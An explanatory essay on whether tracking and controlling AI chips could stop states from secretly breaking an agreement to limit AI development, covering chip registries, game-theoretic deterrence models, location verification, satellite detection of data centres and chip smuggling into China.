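# Can compute governance alone prevent defection in an AI development race?

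## What is the argument that controlling compute would prevent defection?

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence through the chips it runs on. Building a leading AI system takes an enormous amount of computing power, or "compute", and most of it comes from specialised chips that very few companies know how to make. A government that decides who gets these chips, or merely knows where they are, therefore has some influence over who can build the most capable systems. The United States used this influence in October 2022, when it banned the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations.

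A more ambitious version would apply such control between rival states that had agreed to limit AI development or pursue it jointly. Each would worry that the other was secretly continuing its own development. Some advocates of an agreement think controlling the chips would resolve this worry, perhaps with few other measures.

The agreement would aim to end an AI race, in which states or companies hurry to build more capable AI because each expects to lose something important if another gets there first. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warned that major powers increasingly see advanced AI as a national security priority, which raises the risk of an arms race. Katja Grace questions the "race" label in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), doubting that going fast is clearly good even for a purely selfish competitor. If she is right, secret defection is less tempting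 than talk of a race suggests. The competitors are also unevenly matched. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts total American compute at about ten times China's.

### The 2024 exchange

The shortest version of the argument appears in a comment thread. *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (2024), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer niplav, uses a simulation to estimate whether the United States should race China to transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. niplav guessed how soon each country would get there, how likely the result was to cause human extinction and how good the future would otherwise be, then drew many random samples from those guesses. On a scale where extinction is 0 and a safe success by a multinational consortium is 1, racing averaged 0.754 and standing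 aside while China went ahead averaged 0.722.

niplav then let the United States try to talk China into the consortium. At a 10% chance of success the attempt was worth 0.748, slightly less than racing, and at 20% it was worth 0.774, slightly more. The inputs are personal guesses and the margins are thin, so the ranking itself should not carry much weight. The more interesting thing is an omission. In the simulation nobody cheats: once China joins the consortium, the consortium holds. Suppose instead that a consortium which one member secretly betrays is worth no more than standing aside. On niplav's other numbers, with a 20% chance of getting a deal, seeking one then beats racing only if the deal would hold about 63% of the time or more.

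In the comments, one reader who favoured an international project said they were not advocating that a country pause alone while its opponent carried on. The discussion then moved to a model with four outcomes: there is no agreement and both countries race, both join and keep their word, both join and China secretly defects, or both join and the United States does so. The reader argued that defection becomes unlikely if everyone can track the compute supply chain and the shared project is the only body that is supposed to handle compute.

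A sceptical reply was that much better algorithms probably remain undiscovered, and that they might need less compute or a different kind, which a defector could then use. Federated learning, in which each site computes updates on its own data and sends only the updates to a central point, might also take over part of the training of advanced systems, which would make the chips that countries already own matter more.

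These two short remarks include no numbers, but more elaborate proposals depend on the same conditions. niplav's consortium takes its name from the *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a plan by the AI company Conjecture for a moratorium on large training runs (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas). According to Conjecture, members would have to monitor and control AI hardware to make the moratorium last, and when the plan was written, most commercial buyers anywhere could purchase the leading chips without anyone tracking them.

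### Three ways to break an agreement

"Defection" covers at least three kinds of behaviour, and chip controls bear on them very differently.

A covert project is a secret AI programme run by a party that claims to be keeping the agreement. The advocate in the thread had this case in mind, and tracking is supposed to address it.

A government can withdraw openly, either by announcing that it is leaving or by ceasing to comply in full view. There is then nothing to detect, and from a perfect record of every chip on earth the other governments would learn only how large a stock the departing government starts with. How far that government gets depends on which chips are physically within its reach.

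A member can also misuse the shared project itself, for instance by copying a finished model for national use or by running unauthorised work on chips it helps to operate. Counting chips would not detect this, because every chip would be where the records place it. Even monitoring what the chips do would not help against an engineer who leaves with a copy of the model.

### Training, FLOP and thresholds

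Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which consist of a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, chips process vast quantities of data and adjust those numbers until the network does its task well. Each use of the trained model is called an "inference". One training run takes far more compute than one inference, but inference takes more compute in total because popular services answer millions of users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload.

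Analysts measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations), and the speed of a chip by how many it performs per second. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training. To compare mixed stocks of chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

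These figures determine how long the machines must run. The table assumes that the chips achieve 40% of their top speed, which is plausible for a well-run cluster.

| Size of training run | 1,000 H100s | 20,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 3 days | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.5 months | 2 weeks | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 5 months | 1 month |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 4 years | 9.5 months |

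*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same research by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, puts AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, at under 10²³ FLOP. It places AlphaFold 2 two orders of magnitude below models like GPT-4, which implies about 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. In February 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶. The compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every six months. If that pace has continued since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the largest runs of late 2026 use on the order of 10²⁷ FLOP. This figure is a projection, as leading developers now seldom publish how much compute they use.

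A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a developer must report a run, get approval for it or abandon it. The best-known example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required American developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required owners to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at the speed given above. An agreement to end a race would more likely use its threshold as a ceiling, which would give a party much more reason to hide large training runs than a reporting requirement does.

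### The argument in five premises

The advocate in the 2024 thread stated two conditions. To get from them to the conclusion that defection is unlikely, the argument needs five premises:

1. Dangerous AI capability requires a large number of specialised chips.
2. Other parties can count those chips and follow them from the factory onwards.
3. Once the shared project holds the chips, no rival project has enough left.
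4. The other parties catch a cheat in time, before a covert project produces anything decisive.
5. Getting caught brings a response that the cheat fears.

The second premise is tracking the supply chain, and the third is exclusive handling by the shared project. The other three premises are implicit in the thread.

The five premises support two separate arguments. If dangerous capability takes many chips and the shared project has nearly all of them, a defector fails even if nobody notices. If the others can track the chips, spot a covert project early and make its owner regret it, a sensible government does not start one. Either effect can hold without the other. A state with a few thousand unrecorded chips in a disused mine might never be discovered and still fail, while a state with plenty of chips might be able to succeed but hold back because discovery is nearly certain. An objection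 that defeats one argument may therefore leave the other intact, and "compute governance works" can mean either that defection would fail or that governments would be deterred from trying it.

There is good evidence that leading systems need many chips. The compute used to train notable AI models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, according to Sastry and colleagues, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Cheaper computing therefore accounts for a factor of roughly 40 to 90. Most of the rest came from developers buying more chips. They did so because a model's performance improves as its training compute grows, following regular mathematical relationships known as "scaling laws".

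The step from there to *dangerous* capability is less certain. Scaling laws predict how well a model does at its training task, such as guessing the next word of a text. They are less reliable for the particular abilities an agreement would be concerned with, which sometimes appear suddenly. Some of these abilities also take little compute. AlphaFold 2 outperformed people at protein structure prediction using an amount of compute that 1,000 H100s could supply in three days. Heim and colleagues conclude that compute controls best suit risks from a small number of compute-intensive models. The first premise is therefore plausible for the general systems that a race is mostly about, but false for some narrow ones.

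The figures on inference complicate the third premise. If most AI chips are used to answer queries, "the shared project handles the compute" could mean that the project also takes over the chips behind search engines and chatbots, which would be a huge transfer of commercial property. Or it could mean that the project has a monopoly only on large training runs, and companies keep the rest. Governments would accept the second reading far more readily, but it leaves an enormous stock of capable chips in national hands. An owner could switch those chips from inference to training, and the premise that no rival has enough compute left would then be false. The argument would have to depend on somebody noticing the switch.

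No property of chips guarantees that the fifth premise is true. The parties to an agreement could stop supplying chips to a government that cheats, but this would matter little to one that has already stockpiled enough for its purpose. Any stronger response has to involve something other than compute controls.

### Why chips make a better handle than data, algorithms or people

Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for controlling compute. They argue that it has four properties that the other inputs to AI development (data, algorithms and skilled people) mostly lack.

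Large concentrations of compute are detectable. An AI supercomputer contains tens of thousands of chips and sits in an industrial building with heavy cooling and its own power supply. Amazon announced one with 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. An owner could try to hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though as of early 2024 no one had shown this to work for an AI supercomputer. An observer who found the building would still not know what the machines inside were computing.

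Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever has the chips can keep others from using them. It is also rivalrous, meaning that two users cannot use the same chip capacity at once. Data and algorithms are different, since anyone who has a published method can copy it very easily. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

In a race between states, however, excludability can hinder control of compute as well as help it, because whoever possesses the chips can deny others access. Before delivery, the manufacturer or exporting country can refuse to ship them. Once the chips are in a data centre on a government's own soil, that government can shut out everyone else, including inspectors. The best reason for adding a shared project to the argument is that pooling the chips would change who possesses them.

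Compute is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, so a treaty can set a numerical limit on compute. It could hardly do the same for research talent, because no comparable measure exists and citation counts are a poor substitute.

The chip supply chain is also concentrated, with a few firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A verification system therefore needs the consent of relatively few companies. However, this concentration helps only with controlling new chips, and only until a party to the agreement builds its own supply.

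Much of Sastry and colleagues' case concerns governments regulating companies within their reach, through cloud providers, permits and courts. Enforcement between rivals is harder. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that without cooperative access and trust, hardware would need better protection against tampering, and all sides would have to audit it for secret "backdoors". The four properties make compute easier to govern than the alternatives, but it could still be hard to govern when a state is determined to cheat.

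### What "alone" rules out

An agreement that relied on compute governance alone could require chips to be registered, metered and handed to a shared project, and could cap the size of training runs. It could also let inspectors into data centres to count the hardware and check how it is being used. It could not restrict what researchers study or publish, let inspectors read code or question staff in laboratories, or rely on spies and informers.

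Few serious proposals rely on compute controls alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines chip tracking with interviews, because a data centre involves many people, including the technicians who service the cooling. It also provides for sting operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers of prohibited chips, and for intelligence on whether states are obtaining hardware through unofficial channels. The proposal also relies on whistleblowers, because states would probably sign such a treaty only at a time of widespread alarm about AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists human-led audits and whistleblower protections alongside its technical methods. Sastry and colleagues are enthusiastic about compute, but write that governing it "is not the whole story of AI governance".

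Few people who have worked out the details argue that compute governance alone would prevent defection. The claim is still worth testing because governments are most likely to refuse the measures that go beyond it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects resistance from states that see verification as a threat to their security or as meddling in their domestic affairs. Registering hardware is a much smaller concession than letting foreign officials question a country's scientists.

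## When does the risk of being caught deter a defector?

A government that has signed an agreement to limit AI must decide whether to comply without being sure what the other side is doing. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, has two standard models of this choice. In both, each of two sides chooses to hold back or race, and both would rather hold back together than race together. The models differ in what each side would do if it were sure the other was complying.

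In a prisoner's dilemma, a side would cheat even if it expected the other to keep its word. Racing pays better whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had both held back. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, a side would keep its word if it expected the other to do the same, and would race only for fear that the other was racing. Mutual restraint is then stable once each side is confident that the other will hold back, but so is mutual racing.

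Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats a pause between two AI powers as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, is an assurance game. In their view such a race risks war, loss of control over the AI, and an extreme concentration of power even inside the winning country. Both works use made-up payoffs, and only comparisons within a row mean anything:

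| What one side receives if | both restrain | it alone races | it alone restrains | both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (Gan) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Assurance game (Katzke and Futerman) | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In an assurance game, verification only has to show each side that the other is not racing. It does not need to change the payoffs. This is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a side that knows its rival is complying still does better by cheating, so detection must also lead to consequences that the cheating side wants to avoid.

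Which game the parties are in depends on how dangerous they think AI is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, calculates the level of danger at which the game changes. Suppose the builder of superintelligence gains W if it goes well, but there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which everyone loses D. Racing against a rival who has stopped is then worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is less than the 0 from mutual restraint whenever p exceeds W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, that threshold is 10%.

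A government just above that line might still race. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good and that both sides are equally likely to win. Under those assumptions, at an 11% chance of catastrophe, restraint is the better choice only for a government at least 90% confident that the other will also restrain itself. At 20%, 44% confidence is enough, and at 9%, no level of confidence is. How bad losing is also affects the confidence needed, although it doesn't move the line. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at a 20% chance of catastrophe rises from 44% to 71%.

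niplav gave this kind of sensitivity as a problem with adding defection to the simulation of a US–Chinese race: game theory is "very brittle", and small changes in the payoffs can change the result drastically. Since nobody knows the payoffs to within a few per cent, a model can show which considerations matter but cannot certify that an agreement would hold.

The two sides may have different incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. If catastrophe seems bad enough to them, both pause. If it seems somewhat less bad, they face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. When they are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. But if one is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard races, because the laggard sees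 a small chance of overtaking. An agreement that only reassures each side that the other will pause would not stop such a laggard from racing.

### A race with no agreement

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), contains no agreement. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward rivals. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

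Each team takes the precautions that serve it best given what the others do. The danger rises with enmity and, in most cases, with the number of teams. It falls as μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, increases.

Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise as teams learn more about capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows anyone's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity lowers the risk in the last two cases to 19% and 23%.

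This result does not directly count against tracking chips under an agreement. The model has no treaty, no detection of breaches and no penalty, so the teams can use what they know about each other only for racing. A chip registry would tell each side roughly how close the other is, but it would also show whether the other side is complying. The result is more worrying if the agreement collapses, because the parties would go back to racing with a good knowledge of each other's strength.

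### A condition for deterrence

Once there is an agreement, four quantities decide whether a covert project is worth starting:

- d is the chance that the other parties catch it in time.
- s is the chance that it succeeds if they do not.
- G is what the cheat gains from success.
- L is the penalty if the others catch it.

Measure G and L against keeping the agreement, which counts as 0, and let an uncaught project that fails count as 0 too. Cheating then pays when

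(1 − d)sG > dL

A defector is therefore deterred only if d is above sG/(sG + L). With illustrative values of G = 100 and L = 50, if an uncaught project has an even chance of success (s = 0.5), the other parties need a better than 50% chance of catching it. If its chance of success is only 5% (s = 0.05), a detection chance of about 9% is enough. If there is no penalty (L = 0), only certain detection deters.

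*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies a similar test, in which a side defects if it values the extra chance of winning more than it fears the extra risk of catastrophe. The most stable agreement is therefore the one that gives the first defector the smallest advantage.

Compute controls can raise d through tracking and inspection, and lower s by preventing a defector from getting chips. Better algorithms raise s again because a defector can do more with the same hidden chips, and spreading training across scattered sites may lower d.

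The cheat also chooses how big a project to run. A small one is easier to hide and less likely to succeed. With the same invented G and L, three sizes might compare like this:

| Covert project | d | s | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 5 | No |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 21 | 15 | Yes |
| Large | 0.9 | 0.8 | 8 | 45 | No |

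Inspectors who are very good at finding large projects will not deter a defector if a medium-sized project is still worth the gamble. If a better algorithm raised the small project's chance of success to 0.3, its expected gain would rise from 4.5 to 27, making it the best of the three choices.

Deterring a project is also different from making it fail. At the threshold, a government that cheats anyway succeeds a quarter of the time if s = 0.5 and less than 5% of the time if s = 0.05. The distinction matters because a government decides using its own estimates, and one that is too optimistic about its chances may cheat even when the true odds should deter it.

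Gan's example makes the same point more starkly. An uncaught breakout always succeeds, and the only penalty for being caught is that the other side resumes racing. With the payoffs in the table of games, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a breakout, even though it would still succeed 68% of the time.

The most detailed recent proposal relies on a low chance that cheating succeeds. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2026, the United States and China follow a recommended "Plan A" that delays superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project stays hidden and also moves fast enough at under 10%, and concludes that starting one would not be worth it. That conclusion also depends on a penalty for getting caught. If victory is worth 100, a chance just under 10% is worth almost 10, so without a penalty, cheating would beat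 keeping the agreement.

If China signed, it would benefit from the agreement slowing America down whether or not it cheated, so that benefit isn't a reason to cheat, although one reader argued that it is. A stronger reason is that a covert project that falls short may still leave its owner in a better position when the agreement ends. If that advantage is worth 20 in the example with s = 0.05, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 9% to 32%.

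### Warning time

The risk of detection deters a defector only if detection would come early enough. If inspectors find a covert project a week before it produces a decisive system, other governments can do very little about it. The warning time, from discovery to the point of no return, must be longer than those governments need to respond.

Gan models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Catching up takes longer than six months because much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Monitoring that takes 31 months on average to find such a project has a 32% chance of finding it within those 12 months.

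However, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Two years in, a covert project would catch up in 5.7 months, and the same monitoring would have only about a 17% chance of finding it in time. The parties can pay for more monitoring, but after month 18.9, enough monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If the leader takes two months to restart its programme after an alarm, that point comes earlier, at month 10.9. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up even faster, in 4.4 months if it started at the beginning of the pause.

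Gan chose these inputs for illustration, and the dates depend on the debatable assumption that the follower wins once it passes the paused leader. In the same calibration, a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the final milestone first. The mechanism is more believable than the dates. Warning time shrinks in the model because the stock of chips grows, so an agreement that also froze the stock would stop warning time from shrinking, at least until better algorithms began to shorten it again.

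Scarce compute also gives inspectors more time, because the same training run takes longer on fewer chips. Under the monitoring in Gan's example, a project that took 24 months instead of 12 would face a 54% chance of timely detection instead of 32%. Limiting chips can therefore raise d as well as lower s, unless the smaller project is so much harder to spot that this offsets the extra time.

### Does fear of AI remove the motive?

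So far this section has assumed a government that wants what a covert project could give it. In 2026, people discussing Plan A and a more drastic proposal to dismantle the chip supply chain disagreed about whether such a government would exist. One argued that if there were enough political will for either plan, Washington and Beijing would be so afraid of AI that neither would want to attempt a covert project. Another replied that each country could still gain power over the other by building somewhat stronger AI than would be best for the two together, and that if they thought AI was very dangerous, they would set a lower limit and still cheat on it. The first speaker's side also argued that countries sometimes honour commitments even when cheating would benefit them.

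Several analyses suggest that fear of a race's dangers can encourage cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race endangers even its winner, so every leading nation has a strong reason to avoid one. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived risks exceed the advantage of being first, though countries may still race. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

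Much of the disagreement comes from how people picture the choice. If the only options are to build superintelligence or not, enough fear does remove the motive to cheat. But a real agreement would set a limit, and a country could cheat by exceeding it slightly. Suppose, again with invented values, that one step past the limit gives the cheating country an advantage worth 10, costs its rival 10, and adds danger worth 6 to each. Together the two countries lose 12, so the agreement forbids the step, but the cheating country gains 4. If the step added danger worth 12 to each, the cheating country would lose by taking it. However, countries that afraid would probably have set the limit lower, where the next step is less dangerous and may be tempting again. Fear is therefore a better safeguard against a dash for superintelligence than against small breaches, which can add up.

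Fear also has to be stronger to deter a government when cheating is easy to hide. A reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario asked what would happen if both governments had an algorithm so efficient that either could run superintelligence without the other knowing. Each would then have to choose to hold back, knowing that the other might already have gone ahead. The reader called this a "significantly higher bar" than supporting the deal in the first place.

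Too much fear of a renewed race can even make the penalty less credible. When Gan raises the chance of catastrophe in such a race to 80%, the leader would rather let a breach pass than start racing again, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* similarly questions whether governments would destroy a defector's data centres if their own might be next.

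Plan A does not rely on either government being afraid. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the agreement has to be "trustless", so that each side benefits even if it expects the other to try as hard as it can to cheat. The plan therefore calls for joint control over the supply of new chips and for both sides to know where all existing chips are.

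## Can the world's AI chips be counted and followed?

Locating existing chips, as Plan A requires, is much harder than controlling the supply of new ones. New AI chips come from a few factories, where officials can be stationed. But a chip that Nvidia sold in 2023 may have changed hands several times since, and could now be in any of tens of thousands of buildings.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how feasible it is to follow new chips and find hidden ones as the number of chips needed to break an agreement falls. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI work.) They conclude that following new chips remains feasible even when small numbers matter, because inspectors would track each chip individually. Finding hidden chips gets harder as the number falls, and they expect this part of verification to fail first. They assess only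 technical feasibility and leave out law, commerce and national sovereignty, any of which could stop a tracking system before technical limits do.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

The supply chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC, the dominant manufacturer, uses these machines to make logic chips, which do the calculating. Three other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the logic chip and supplies it with data. TSMC then joins logic and memory in a single package, which no other company does at comparable scale. Server makers install the finished processors in servers, which they sell to data centre owners.

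| Stage | Main firms | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Machines, their locations, spare parts and service visits |
| Fabrication of logic chips | TSMC | Wafers, and the working chips on each wafer, by customer |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks, by buyer |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished processors, by serial number |
| Servers | Dell, Super Micro and others | Processors in each server, its buyer and its delivery address |
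| Data centre | Cloud companies, AI developers, governments | Serial numbers in the racks, compared with the delivery records |

An inspector with all these counts could check them against one another. Every processor needs logic, memory and packaging, so a firm that secretly diverted a tenth of its output would have to explain missing parts at several companies in different countries. Koopmanschap and Barten also think nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. If tracking broke down, the parties could halt production.

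However, even an accurate count of chips doesn't show who will use them if the customer lies. In October 2024, researchers found a TSMC-made component inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that US rules have barred from receiving such components since 2020. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with China, TSMC had made nearly three million of these components for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own product and then diverted them to Huawei. A corresponding record of memory sales might have raised suspicion, since somebody had to obtain memory for all those processors.

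After packaging, a processor may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company, which then rents it to someone else. The best place to start a record of each chip is therefore the packaging plant, before the supply chain spreads out.

### How a chip registry would work

Much like a land registry, a chip registry records each chip's identity, owner and location, and the parties to a sale must update the record. The record starts at the factory and ends when someone destroys the chip. Inspectors would need to see the remains, because otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap.

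People who design verification systems largely agree that AI chips should be tracked. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations. One of the seven, *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also proposes inspections of chip factories.

The technology for a chip registry is fairly simple. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a registry could be ready in less than a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and calls registries "near-term", meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Identifying each chip reliably is still an open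 problem, because a forger can copy a printed serial number. Tiny manufacturing variations in each chip might serve as a fingerprint, but Ansari notes that this needs more research.

In the MIRI proposal, countries declare their data centres and chips, and inspectors visit to check that a random sample of the chips is present. The samples can be small. If 1% of a country's declared chips were missing, a random check of 300 would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time, whether the country had declared a hundred thousand chips or ten million. To stop owners from moving chips between visits, the inspectors would install cameras and control the exits.

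None of this would reveal chips that a country never declared. But a registry that began today would soon cover most of the world's compute, because the industry is growing so fast. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to the research institute Epoch AI. If that continued and every new chip were registered, the chips that existed when the registry began would supply about 40% of all compute after one year and 16% after two. An agreement that froze chip production would keep the older chips' share from falling. In Gan's model, a freeze also stops warning time from shrinking, so the parties would have to choose between keeping the stock of chips stable and having more of it registered.

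### Checking location by signal delay

A registry records where a chip is claimed to be. To test the claim remotely, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. The server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the server sends the number, the chip is at most 300 km away. The true distance is shorter because signals in real cables travel more slowly than that and take detours.

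Suppose a company registers a chip in Singapore and then ships it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. However good the connection is, the chip now needs at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Network congestion also delays replies, so the method can confirm that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. A working system therefore needs servers in many places. Ansari cites an estimate of several dozen servers and a total cost below $1 million over several years.

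The main weakness is that someone could extract the chip's key and load it into another device in Singapore, which would answer for the chip while the chip ran in Shenzhen. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that existing chips were probably not secure against the most capable states, and that secure ones were at least two years away. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that strongly tamper-resistant location hardware still needed research and development. It might be quicker to enclose existing chips in a tamper-proof case with a small security processor. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the cases would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit, but fitting them would require finding the chips first.

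Chips can also stop responding to location checks, and a covert project would presumably keep its chips off the internet. The registry would then list them as missing, which is useful, but the checks would be little help in finding them.

A commercial version of chip tracking already exists. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) would have to run its Fleet Intelligence program, which can report where processors are so that American officials can audit them. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia and other companies had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The program shows that the basic method is practical with customers who want to keep buying from Nvidia. Tracking would be much harder if a government had physical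 possession of the chips and years to attack them.

Counting and locating chips are among the more mature measures. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chip that record how much computing it does, are the least developed. By one estimate, these would take 18 months to four years to build and another four years to spread widely enough.

### Finding the chips already sold

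Koopmanschap and Barten report Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million AI chips. A correction in Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that this figure is in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different. The figure was current in the first half of 2026, and the stock has grown considerably since then. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter alone.

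Sales records are the best starting point. Epoch AI used public information to attribute 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Such figures are rough. The April 2026 correction removed about a million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had counted by mistake.

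Finding out who owns the chips is also much easier than finding out which building they are in. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which draws on permits, company documents and satellite images, covered facilities with only 15% of the stock of AI chips. The catalogue was limited to the biggest sites, and a government would have more staff and legal powers, so a government should be able to locate more of the chips.

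A government with legal powers can also require owners to declare their chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that organisations declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. The paper treats ownership as less sensitive than use, since a list of buildings does not help a competitor copy a model. Such a list might help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

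Satellites can search for what nobody declares. The most recognisable feature of an AI data centre is its cooling equipment, which depends heavily on its size:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | How much it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on such a small building (about 2,000 m²) |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
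| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few outdoor condensers | Fits in a 12-metre container |

The figure of 10 MW comes largely from one open-source project, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four misses are very little evidence, and intelligence agencies have better images. But none of those data centres' owners was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberately concealed sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The table is also based on H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a 10 MW site built in 2026 holds more computing power than the table shows.

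Electricity records have similar limits. Unlike most offices and shops, a data centre draws a large, steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States had 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity above 10,000 MW. Inspectors could plausibly visit the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW. But 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses have similar consumption. Inspectors also need the local utility's cooperation, and a site with its own generator would not appear in the utility's records.

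Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory and treating the search for secret data centres as a supplement. Lost AI chips are hard to find because they have no physical signature that distinguishes them from other computers at a distance. Informers and intelligence agencies could help find them, but an agreement that relied on compute governance alone would not use either.

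### Smuggling into China

The United States has restricted AI chip sales to China since 2022, which makes China the best available test of whether anyone can keep track of chips, and the results are poor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000.

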